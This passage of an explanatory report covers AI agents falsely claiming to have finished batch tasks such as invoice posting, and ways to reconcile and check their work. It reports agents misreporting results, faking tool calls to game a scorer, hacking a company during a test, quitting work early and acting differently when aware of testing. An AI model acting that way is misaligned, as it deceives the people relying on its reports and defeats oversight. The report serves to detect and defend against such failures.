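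These agents had usually done real work. One merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the request the user wanted updated still showed conflicts. An invoice agent would make the same mistake if it posted every amount correctly in the books of the wrong subsidiary. Another of the agents reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check it relied on had tested the previous version.

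Some of the errors were in the summary itself. One agent created four to-do files and reported that pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the true total was 10. Another ran a program that checks code for errors and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The remaining line ended with "No fixes applied", and the agent reported "All clean". The line meant only that the program had changed nothing, and a later check found a formatting error. An agent could easily misread a message such as "import finished" from an accounting program in the same way.

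The 69.3% is a share of the errors that users noticed and agents admitted. Users may notice a broken feature more readily than a wrong count, so the true mix of errors could be different.

For the second sample, Yang and colleagues took reports from randomly chosen sessions to measure how common false claims are. One researcher compared each report with the agent's records, and another verified the result. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 100 of those contained two or more. The share of individual claims that were false may be far below 37%, because a report can make many claims. The developers worked on public projects and had agreed to have their sessions logged, so the rates may be different for company software.

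False claims took time to sort out. After a user challenged one, the conversation continued for an average of 4.3 more user turns, and the agent spent a median of 5.6 minutes responding and running commands.

The records often contained enough evidence to expose a false claim. Yang and colleagues built a checker with GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7%. A supervisor who asks a second model to "check this report" may therefore miss about four in ten unfaithful claims.

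### Progress reports during a run

In a long batch, an agent's claim that it is done may matter before the final report, because many agent programs stop when the model signals that it has finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run in which an agent was meant to restore a customer's internet speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The agent declared the job done at 27.5 megabits per second, and the program stopped.

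Wang and colleagues measured how often progress reports are wrong by adapting τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers determined the correct label by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the system and reading its state.

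GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the correct label more than 90% of the time before acting and nearly 90% of the time after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Among the five systems that did worst in the middle of a task, most of the wrong labels were for a stage the agent had already passed. Between 10% and 18% marked the task as complete too early.

Three newer models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, had the opposite weakness. They were right 74% to 100% of the time midway through a task, but only 48% to 64% of the time once it was complete. (The figures for GPT-6 Astra ignore a formatting error in its labels.) When they mislabeled a completed task, they always named an earlier stage, so they understated their progress. On an invoice run, an agent that made this error would list posted invoices as unfinished, and a clerk who trusted the list might post them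 twice.

Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scripted tasks so they could ask for a report at fixed points. Six of the seven systems in the main test did significantly worse on reports requested before the task was finished than on those requested afterwards, by between 29 and 89 percentage points. Wrong labels caused only part of this gap, because the agent often left out the report or went straight on to its next tool call.

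In another test on these tasks, the researchers removed a tool the agent needed for the last step and told it that another system would handle that step. The task was still unfinished, but the rate of false completion claims rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine systems. Because the researchers made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. An invoice agent faces a similar situation when it forwards an invoice to the purchasing department for approval. It has done its part, but the company still hasn't recorded what it owes.

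Wang and colleagues conclude that software should check an agent's progress reports against an independent record of the task, where one exists, and should not use the reports alone to decide when to stop.

### Why agents overclaim

The leading explanation for false claims of completion is that training can reward them. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader can't tell whether the agent did the work, a confident false claim scores as well as a true one, and admitting that the work is incomplete may score lower.

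Smyth and colleagues add that claiming to have done work takes much less effort than doing it. On an easy task, a false claim would save little, so the agent may as well do the work. On a long and tedious one, reading another 200 files takes many more steps, while claiming to have read them still takes only a sentence. They also suggest that some training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished an agent that aims to finish from one that aims to report having finished, and the difference would appear only on harder jobs.

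Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Wen and colleagues that training on human ratings can make models more convincing without making them correspondingly more correct. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what software will return to an agent. During training, it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

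Some agents have faked evidence. The research organisation METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. According to Smyth and colleagues, the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. A log is therefore weak evidence if the agent can write to it.

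The link between these findings and everyday overclaiming is still conjecture. OpenAI blamed its graders when its o3 model made false claims about its own actions. It is well placed to know, but its diagnosis covers only one model. METR found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks, which fits the idea that agents overclaim when work takes a lot of effort, but hard tasks differ from easy ones in other ways too. Smyth and colleagues did not test any of their explanations, and Yang and colleagues leave the effect of rewards to future training experiments.

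Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main cause. In OverclaimBench, an agent working alone had the record of its tool calls in its context. Wang and colleagues told models the true stage of the task. In the six systems with a significant gap between unfinished and finished tasks, telling them closed at most about a sixth of the gap.

OpenAI tried to correct o3's behaviour by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models overclaimed in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%. The models might have done worse without the training, so these results don't prove that it failed. The training may also have taught a narrower lesson than OpenAI wanted, since it used impossible tasks and every task in OverclaimBench was possible. An agent can learn to report that a file is missing without learning to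 report that it stopped reading after 80 files.

### Whether newer models are more truthful

The evidence doesn't show steady improvement in how truthfully agents report their work. The main figures come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's card lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for Claude Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs, so a low rate of false claims in one kind of work is evidently weak evidence of a low rate in another.

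Reports on OpenAI's recent models are less encouraging. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the model did not meet the company's safety standards. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report by The New Stack that OpenAI's own tests found GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November, twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen notes that the headline doesn't give the basis for comparison.

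The clearest figure for Anthropic's newest models comes from the system card. Claude Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests, as Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 is the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* also includes advice for when a turn ends before the work is done. Stopping early is not a false claim if the agent reports it, but on a batch run each early stop leaves items that the agent must either disclose or pass off as done. OverclaimBench tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but not Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

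Low rates of false claims in a developer's own tests also call for some caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's audit linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's card gives little indication of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. If it makes a model more candid, the rate of false claims on a company's real invoices will be higher than the published rate.

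## Accounting for every item before summarising

A company that can't rely on an agent's count needs another one. Ordinary software can produce it if the run follows five steps in order:

1. Fix the manifest before the run starts, with an ID for each invoice that never changes.
2. Record a status for each invoice from the accounting program's response, not from the agent's description.
3. Read each posted entry back from the books and compare it with the manifest.
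4. Reconcile, which means checking that the invoices in each final status add up to the manifest, in number and in value.
5. Write the summary.

The manifest is written before the work starts because an agent that builds it while working will leave an unopened invoice off both the manifest and the results, and comparing the two won't reveal the omission. The summary is written after that comparison, since any earlier version can only repeat the agent's claims.

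### One status for every invoice

When the agent posts an invoice, the accounting program returns an entry number or an error. The software that carries out the tool call can copy that response into a log the agent can't edit. The agent can still explain why it set an invoice aside, but the explanation belongs in a separate field and doesn't change the status.

An entry number shows that the program accepted the request, so the software then looks up the entry. A failure partway through can leave an entry with missing fields, so the software needs to check the entry's contents as well as its existence. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) count an invoice as recorded only if the row exists and both its invoice ID and its amount match the request (*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*). Their check returns true, false or unknown, where "unknown" covers systems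 in which a new entry takes a while to appear in searches.

For the run of 500 invoices, five final statuses are enough:

| Final status | What the records show | Invoices | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted and read back | The entry is in the books and matches the manifest | 481 | $928,820 |
| Posted, not read back | The program accepted the entry, but the lookup gave no clear answer | 9 | $18,000 |
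| Failed | The agent couldn't process the invoice, and the books contain no entry | 6 | $6,180 |
| Awaiting a decision | A person has to settle something first | 3 | $45,000 |
| Skipped as a duplicate | The books already contain an entry for the same bill | 1 | $2,000 |
| Total | | 500 | $1,000,000 |

The first two rows make up the 490 invoices the agent reported as done, and the other three make up its 10 exceptions. The two unreadable invoices from lot 7 are among the six failures, and the $41,000 invoice is one of the three awaiting a decision.

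The agent's count therefore appears accurate, but nine of the 490 are provisional. If later lookups find no entry for any of them, $18,000 is missing from the books. The software should repeat those lookups, and nobody should post the invoices again in the meantime.

The skipped duplicate needs no payment, but it counts as an exception because the agent may have mistaken a new bill for an old one. The log should include the number of the earlier entry so that a clerk can compare the two.

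Every invoice must have exactly one final status, so the definitions have to cover ambiguous cases. An invoice that fails once and then posts counts as posted. An invoice that is unreadable and matches two suppliers gets one status and two reasons. If a posting request times out, the invoice counts as neither posted nor failed until a lookup shows whether it posted. If no lookup can show this, the invoice counts as awaiting a decision.

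Each invoice also needs a starting status, such as "not started", which the software assigns from the manifest. An invoice the agent never opens keeps that status, and the run can't close while any invoice has it.

### How batch services report partial failure

Commercial batch services already keep a status for each item, partly because a job's overall status gives little information about the items in it. Salesforce's customer-records software can mark a batch "Completed" even if every record in it failed, according to the company's *Handle Failed Records in Batches*. A batch marked "Failed" can contain records that succeeded, and Salesforce doesn't undo them, so resubmitting the whole batch may create duplicates.

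Salesforce tells users to check the Success field in every row of the results. In its sample file, the row for the failed record has an empty ID, so the user has to match that row to the original request by its position. This works only because Salesforce returns results in the same order as the requests.

OpenAI's *Batch API* processes large sets of model requests within 24 hours. Results may not come back in the order of the requests, so each request must have a unique ID. The service writes successful results to one file and failed and expired requests to another, so a user who opens only the first file sees no failures. An example batch in OpenAI's API reference has the status "completed" with 95 requests completed and 5 failed.

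Even the counts for individual requests may need checking. In *Batch API shows “2000 completed, 0 failed”*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer reported receiving only 1,994 results from such a batch. The other six requests were in the error file, with a status code of 0 and no error message. A second customer described a batch with 200 requests completed, none failed and 199 results. These are only two customers' accounts, but anyone can test for the problem by comparing the IDs they submitted with those in the results and error files. In the first case, the 1,994 IDs in the results file and 6 in the error file account for all 2,000 requests and show that six still need an answer.

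Anthropic's *Batches* lists five counts for its similar service: processing, succeeded, errored, canceled and expired. Anthropic's *Create a Message Batch* explains that a batch finishes only when every request has reached one of the last four states. Those four counts must then add up to the size of the batch, and a request that never ran is counted as canceled or expired instead of being left out.

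"Succeeded" here means only that the model returned a message. If a company sent each invoice as a request and the model replied that it couldn't read the document, that request would count as a success. The company would still need its own statuses for the invoices.

### Control totals

A control total is a sum that someone computes independently before a run and compares with the same sum afterwards. Banks use three in the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a US network for payments between bank accounts. According to the *ACH File Overview* from Nacha, which sets the network's rules, each batch ends with a record of the number of entries, their dollar total and a hash total.

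A hash total is a sum of numbers that nobody would normally add up, such as account numbers. The result has no meaning of its own, but it usually changes if one of the numbers does. Take three invoices:

- A: $1,200 to supplier account 1042
- B: $800 to supplier account 2187
- C: $500 to supplier account 3310

The item count is 3, the money total is $2,500 and the hash total is 1042 + 2187 + 3310 = 6539. Each total catches some faults and misses others:

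| Fault | Item count | Money total | Hash total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B never posted | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| B posted twice | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| B missing and A posted twice | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| B posted as $880 | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| C posted to account 3301 | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| A posted $50 too high and B $50 too low | Misses | Misses | Misses |
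| A and B posted to each other's accounts | Misses | Misses | Misses |

When C goes to the wrong supplier, the amount is still right, so only the hash total changes, from 6539 to 6530. The last two faults leave all three totals unchanged because each consists of two errors that cancel.

The errors a total can catch also depend on which numbers it adds up. According to Thomson Reuters' *ACH file*, the ACH hash adds up the identification numbers of the receiving banks. A payment to the wrong account at the right bank would leave the hash unchanged.

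Software that matches each entry to the manifest by ID, amount and supplier would catch every fault in the table. The totals are still useful for checking the matching itself. If a faulty script read only the first 400 rows and found no mismatches, its report would look clean, but its total would be far too low. For the full run, the manifest totals $1,000,000 and the exceptions $53,180, so the ledger should have grown by $946,820, assuming it contains the nine unconfirmed entries. An accountant can check that figure against the ledger in a minute.

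These checks work only if the expected figures come from a source other than the agent, such as purchase orders or a list that a clerk made when the invoices arrived. If the agent filled in the manifest's amounts by reading the invoices, the reconciliation would compare the agent's work with itself. An invoice with no agreed supplier account, such as the $41,000 one, stays out of the hash total until somebody decides which account it belongs to.

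### Retrying without posting twice

Reconciliation finds a double posting only after it has happened, and by then the supplier may have received two payments. The usual cause is a timeout:

1. The agent asks the accounting program to post a $2,000 invoice.
2. The program records the entry, but its reply gets lost on the way back.
3. The agent sees a timeout, assumes that the request failed and sends it again.
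4. The program treats the second request as a new invoice and records another $2,000.

An agent can't tell a lost reply from a lost request. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* points out that it's fairly simple to ensure an action happens at most once (by never retrying) or at least once (by retrying until a confirmation arrives). It's harder to guarantee that the action happens exactly once.

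Retrying a whole batch can repeat work that already succeeded. Lambda, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product that runs short programs on demand, can process messages from a queue in batches. By default, an error puts every message in the batch back in the queue, including those the program has already handled, according to AWS's *Handling errors for an SQS event source in Lambda*. Developers can avoid this by having the program return a list of the failed message IDs, so that Lambda retries only those.

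An idempotency key makes it safe to retry a request. The sender attaches this unique code to the request and reuses it for any retry. *Idempotent requests*, from the payments company Stripe, describes a server that saves its first response under the key. When the same key arrives again, the server returns the saved response without repeating the operation. If the amount or any other detail has changed, it returns an error.

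Stripe may delete idempotency keys once they are 24 hours old and then treats a request with the same key as new, so a run that stops on Friday can't safely resume on Monday by resending everything. Stripe also saves server errors, so repeating a request with the same key may only return the same error, and the agent needs to look up the invoice instead.

Checking for an existing entry before every retry also prevents many duplicates. Mansoor and colleagues tested this on a simulated invoice task with a small Google model, Gemini Flash-Lite. At the highest of three fault levels, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 76% to 20%. The comparison overstates the benefit of checking, because the researchers had told the baseline agent to retry without checking, and the agent that checked also used idempotency keys. Under both methods, nearly every run ended with the invoice recorded, so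 a test only for the invoice's presence would have shown almost no difference.

A lookup can't help if the first request is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 episodes with six simulated services, including billing and email. The six strongest models made few duplicates when only the reply was lost, because they checked before retrying. They did much worse when a check couldn't reveal what had happened:

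| Fault | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still in transit and arrived later | 56% |
| The network delivered one request twice | 74% |

Li proves that better checking can't solve the second problem without a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Whether a request is lost or merely slow, the agent sees a timeout and then a lookup that finds nothing. An agent that always resends lost requests will therefore also resend slow ones, and a slow enough request will arrive after its retry.

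Waiting works if the maximum delay is short and known. When every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to exactly one action in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait did so in only 84%.

When Li let every operation accept a key, agents usually attached one, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry, in one case by adding "-retry1" to it. Agents retried delayed requests with the original key 432 times, and none of those retries produced a duplicate.

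Software should therefore choose the key, for example by building it from the run number and the invoice's ID. The wording of a prompt can lead some models to use the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and an invalid one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off, used the valid key in 39 of 40 trials when the prompt labelled the invalid key "Alternative key string", but in 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models in the same family used the valid key every time.

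Many programs don't accept keys. *RetryBench* allows a retry without a valid key only when there is proof that the first attempt has ended and had no effect. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove this. On an invoice run, a request whose outcome nobody can establish should go to a person. Li's results support this: when agents never sent the delayed request again, 99% of episodes ended with exactly one action.

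The company should also switch off automatic retries in the software that connects the agent to the accounting program, unless they reuse a key. In Li's tests, such retries cut the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the duplicate existed before the model saw any error. In 90% of the main experiment's episodes with a duplicate, the agent's final report listed the task as completed.

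### Checking a claim of completion

An agent that claims to be finished too early can still recover if something checks the claim while the run is open. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for computer-use agents that treats a statement that the task is done as only a proposal. A separate auditor examines the task's wording, recent screenshots and other records of the screen, and the evidence behind earlier checks. It doesn't receive the agent's plan or reasoning, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision.

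In one case, the agent had to fill in a spreadsheet with the host cities of three machine-learning conferences from 2013 to 2019, a total of 21 cells. It claimed to have finished after filling 8. The auditor rejected the claim and accepted the result once the agent had filled all 21. The same model without the auditor left 19 cells blank, pasted a search query into another and failed the task.

That is a single example, and StructAgent's checks are far from perfect. Wu, Zhu and colleagues compared its completion verifier with the benchmark's own scores on 354 runs. The verifier approved 81% of the runs that had succeeded, up from 67% for a version that used only screenshots. Its F1 score of 0.76, which combines that rate with the share of approved runs that had succeeded, implies that more than a quarter of the runs it approved had failed.

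A company can avoid much of this uncertainty when the results are in a database. A short query can count filled cells or posted invoices without a model, and the agent can receive the list of missing IDs and continue. A model is more useful for results that software can't easily count, such as the layout of a document.

### When no exceptions arrive

Critics of exception reporting object that a manager who receives no exceptions can't tell whether every invoice went through, the check never ran, or the job crashed.

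Some software assumes an item succeeded unless it is reported as failed, which is the riskier default. When a Lambda program returns its list of failed messages, AWS treats an empty or missing list as complete success. A program that catches an error but doesn't add the message to the list therefore mistakenly reports success. If the list contains an ID that doesn't exist, however, Lambda treats the whole batch as failed.

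The remedy is to require every run to end with a positive confirmation, such as "500 of 500 invoices accounted for, 0 exceptions", and to count a missing confirmation as a failure. StructAgent's instructions to its verifier apply the same rule: "NO EVIDENCE -> NOT VERIFIED." The confirmation has to come from the reconciliation software, since an agent that can falsely claim to have read 240 files can also falsely claim to have accounted for 500 invoices.

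People will soon stop reading a message that is the same every morning, so the process shouldn't depend on them reading it. The software can withhold the summary until the statuses add up to the manifest, and a separate scheduler can raise an alarm if no summary has arrived by, say, 8 a.m. The manager could still be misled by silence if both systems failed on the same night, so the scheduler should run on different equipment.

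### What reconciliation can't show

A full reconciliation shows that every invoice has a status and that the entries match the manifest, but not that the posted values are right. If a supplier delivers only part of a $1,450 order, an entry for the full $1,450 will still match the purchase order. The manifest may also have no field for the expense category, tax or due date, so the software can't check them against it. The run would still reconcile to the dollar even if all 481 invoices that the software posted and read back had the wrong due date.

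## Finding errors among the items marked done

A wrong due date becomes an exception only if a person or a program checks due dates. The same is true of any other mistake in the 490 invoices the agent reported as done, so a short exception list may just mean that no check covers the mistakes the agent makes.

A company can look for these mistakes with targeted checks of the invoices most likely to be wrong, such as those whose figures don't add up. It can also check a random sample of invoices to estimate how many errors the targeted checks could have missed.

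### Rules

The checks that take the least effort are rules that ordinary software applies to every entry: the date exists, the currency code is real, and the net amount and tax add up to the total. If an invoice lists $1,250 plus $200 tax and the agent enters the total as $1,540 instead of $1,450, the software flags the invoice because the amounts don't add up. An IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, contains two check digits, so software can recognise most mistyped numbers without knowing the right one.

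Other rules compare the entry with company records. The purchase order shows whether the supplier charged more than the agreed price, and the warehouse's delivery records show whether the billed goods arrived.

Software can also check whether the posted value appears anywhere on the document. This catches values that the model made up, but not a real number taken from the wrong place, such as a subtotal entered as the total. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on invoices and order forms. On a collection of real invoices, 85.4% of the values that Qwen3.6-27B extracted were on the page, but only 51.7% were correct, so at least a third were on the page but wrong.

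Rules take very little compute to run, but somebody has to anticipate each kind of error. Jin and colleagues found that arithmetic and check-digit rules added little in their tests, because the wrong values were well formed and the documents had no account numbers with check digits.

### A second reading

A second model can read each invoice without seeing the first model's result, and software can flag the invoices on which the two disagree. Running two models is cheap. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extracted 384 facts from studies of knee surgery, for $3.22 in total.

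Both models were fully right on 315 facts. Comparing their answers would flag the 26 facts on which one did better than the other. But both were wrong on another 15 and only partly right on 28, and a comparison would miss any of these 43 on which they gave the same faulty answer.

Models make the same errors more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

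Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that shared a mistake often outvoted the ones that were right.

An invoice amount can be wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two models will rarely produce the same wrong amount by chance. But both can mistake the subtotal for the total. Suppose the agent gets 20 of the 490 invoices wrong. Comparing its answers with a second model's would flag nearly all 20 if the two models' errors were unrelated. If the second model repeats the agent's mistake on half of them, 10 wrong invoices pass, at an average cost of $80 each.

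Agreement between models is better evidence of correctness for simple facts than for judgements. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, had four leading models extract 22 details from each of 91 research articles. All four agreed on 910 items, of which 4.7% were wrong even after reviewers allowed for differences in wording. The unanimous answer exactly matched the experts' answer 96.6% of the time for the simplest details, but in only 8 of 21 cases for the hardest. On an invoice run, two models that agree on the invoice number are probably right, but their agreement on the expense category is weaker evidence.

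The choice of second model matters too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that when at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 2.1% to 46.5% of the time, depending on the pair.

A company can also look for errors by having the model read each document under two prompts. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, did this with GPT-4o on invoices. One prompt asked for a particular field, such as the tax number, which tends to make the model produce a value even if the invoice has none. The other asked for a list of the values on the page, which tends to leave out inconspicuous ones. A tax number that appears only under the first prompt is therefore suspect. Adding the second prompt to Kumar's other checks cut the error rate among accepted fields, averaged over all possible cut-offs, by about a third.

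### The model's own confidence

An agent can also give a confidence from 0 to 100 with every value, with almost no extra work. These numbers are useful only if wrong values tend to get lower confidence than right ones. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong value has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong value has lower confidence than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

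Suppose two wrong invoices have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a wrong invoice with a right one. The wrong one scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Stated confidence often does poorly on this measure. Jin and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.74, and Kumar found 0.69. But the result depends on the model. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) reports 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 5 on shop receipts and 0.61 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave only 13 different confidence values.

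Kumar also tested log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each piece of text as it wrote it. They scored 0.71. Kumar's explanation is that many errors come from the document. When the scanning software turns a blurred amount into the wrong digits, the model can assign those digits a very high probability as it copies them.

Another approach is to run the same model several times and treat agreement between its answers as confidence. This catches errors that vary between attempts but misses those the model repeats. If it takes the subtotal for the total every time, the wrong answer gets high confidence. Kumar measured an AUROC of 0.74 for five attempts, at five times the cost, and Jin and colleagues found values between 0.54 and 0.73.

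### Judges and classifiers for false successes

Finding false successes requires checking the whole run rather than one value. A common choice is a model judge, a language model that reads the run's log and decides whether the agent completed the task. Advani (2026) found in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* that such judges did badly and that much simpler software did better.

Advani collected 9,876 logged runs from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Wang and colleagues adapted for their study of progress reports. The agents used eight families of models and failed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these failures by checking the agents' closing messages against two lists of phrases. A claim that a refund was complete, for example, made the run a false success, while "I cannot" made it an honest failure. Messages that matched both lists or neither counted as ambiguous. A person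 who reviewed 200 of the sorted runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can verify them. But telecom is only one domain, with about 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in other ways too.

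In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write code to operate a person's shopping, payment and music apps. They finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani could identify false successes without interpreting any wording. Excluding two agent designs that never recorded "fail", 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status were marked "success".

Advani then tested five judges with five different prompts on a sample of 295 τ²-bench runs. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. Giving the judge the benchmark's own list of expected actions didn't help.

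The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, every judge tended to rate the false successes as more complete. AppWorld runs have no closing message, and there the judges treated a long series of actions as a sign of success. Their best AUROC was 0.54.

The simpler software was a text classifier that counts words and pairs of words in the log, gives more weight to those that are rare in other logs, and combines the counts into a score. It learns from runs with known outcomes which words are associated with false success. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks that were not in its training data, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

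Advani had labelled the failures by their closing messages, so the classifier might just have learned the phrase lists. To test this, Advani trained a version on everything except the closing message. When the same tasks could appear in both the training and test data, its AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.93 for a version that used only the closing message. The rest of the log evidently contains much of the same information.

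On AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 using the sequence of requests to the apps. A typical sign of false success was an agent that made many reads, wrote nothing, and then claimed success. But this test compared false successes with honest failures, whereas a supervisor needs to tell false successes from real ones, so the 0.83 from τ²-bench is the better guide.

A classifier with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. When Advani flagged the most suspicious 10% of τ²-bench runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%, but half of the classifier's flags were wrong. If 10 of the company's 490 posted invoices were bad and software flagged the most suspicious 10%, at least 39 of the 49 flags would be false alarms.

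The classifier also needs labelled examples from the same kind of work. It scored only 0.69 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. Changes in the models also matter. A classifier trained on runs from 2024 scored at most 0.73 on newer ones.

Advani's judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, are old by now, and current models may do much better. Yang and colleagues' newer checker caught most unfaithful claims, but it compared each claim with the agent's actions. Advani's judges only assessed whether the agent had completed the task, which may be part of why they did so badly.

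A confident tone can also mislead both kinds of check. When GPT-4o rewrote admissions of failure as claims of success, the classifier changed its verdict in 20% of cases, and two of the judges changed theirs in 24%. For posted invoices, looking up the entry in the books is more reliable than either check. A classifier is more useful for work that leaves no entry to look up, such as answering suppliers' questions by email.

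### From a score to a probability

A misread amount needs a different detector, because the agent did post the invoice. Jin and colleagues trained one on evidence about each field: how sharp the print is, whether separate text-recognition software reads the same value, how the value's position on the page compares with similar documents, and whether a second model agrees. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 without the second model and slightly higher with it in most tests. Position on the page contributed most to the score, which makes sense for errors such as entering a subtotal as the total.

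A high AUROC means that the detector ranks items well. It doesn't mean that a suspicion score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of error. To find the actual chance, the company needs calibration: it takes past invoices that people have checked, groups them by score and counts the errors in each group. Here is an invented example with 1,000 checked invoices:

| Suspicion score | Invoices | Wrong | Probability of error |
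|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 70 | 14 | 20% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 30 | 18 | 60% |

A new invoice with a score of 0.9 has about a 60% chance of being wrong. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 30 invoices, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The company can use these probabilities to decide which invoices to report.

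Kumar used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy fell from 20 percentage points to 3, while the AUROC barely changed. On receipts instead of invoices, the original scores were off by 24 points until Kumar recalibrated them with labelled receipts. A detector can therefore still rank items well in a new kind of work when its probabilities are no longer accurate.

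Kumar also reports that accuracy reached 99.1% after setting aside the least certain 20% of fields. This can't be right. About 26.6% of all fields were wrong, so even if every field set aside was wrong, 6.6% of all fields would be errors left in the accepted 80%, limiting accuracy there to about 92%. The 99.1% figure may apply to a smaller group of high-confidence fields, as the paper's abstract suggests.

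The labelled invoices have to be a fair sample of the work. If the company uses only the invoices that earlier checks flagged, it will overestimate the error rate for the rest.

### Choosing a cut-off that limits errors

In selective prediction, software accepts the results with the highest confidence scores and sends the rest to a person. A company may want to guarantee that, say, no more than 5% of the accepted results are wrong. According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), classical methods don't generally guarantee this. Conformal risk control methods do, and they assume nothing about how the scores are distributed, only that new items come from the same mix as the labelled ones.

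Gurram describes a simple version:

1. Collect documents whose correct values are known, and divide them at random into two halves, keeping all fields of a document together.
2. Train the confidence score on one half.
3. In the other half, count how many fields each possible cut-off would accept and how many of those are wrong.
4. For each cut-off, calculate (1 + wrong fields accepted) ÷ (1 + fields accepted).
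5. Choose the lowest cut-off for which the result is within the target. If there is none, send everything to a person.

With a target of 5%, the calculation might look like this:

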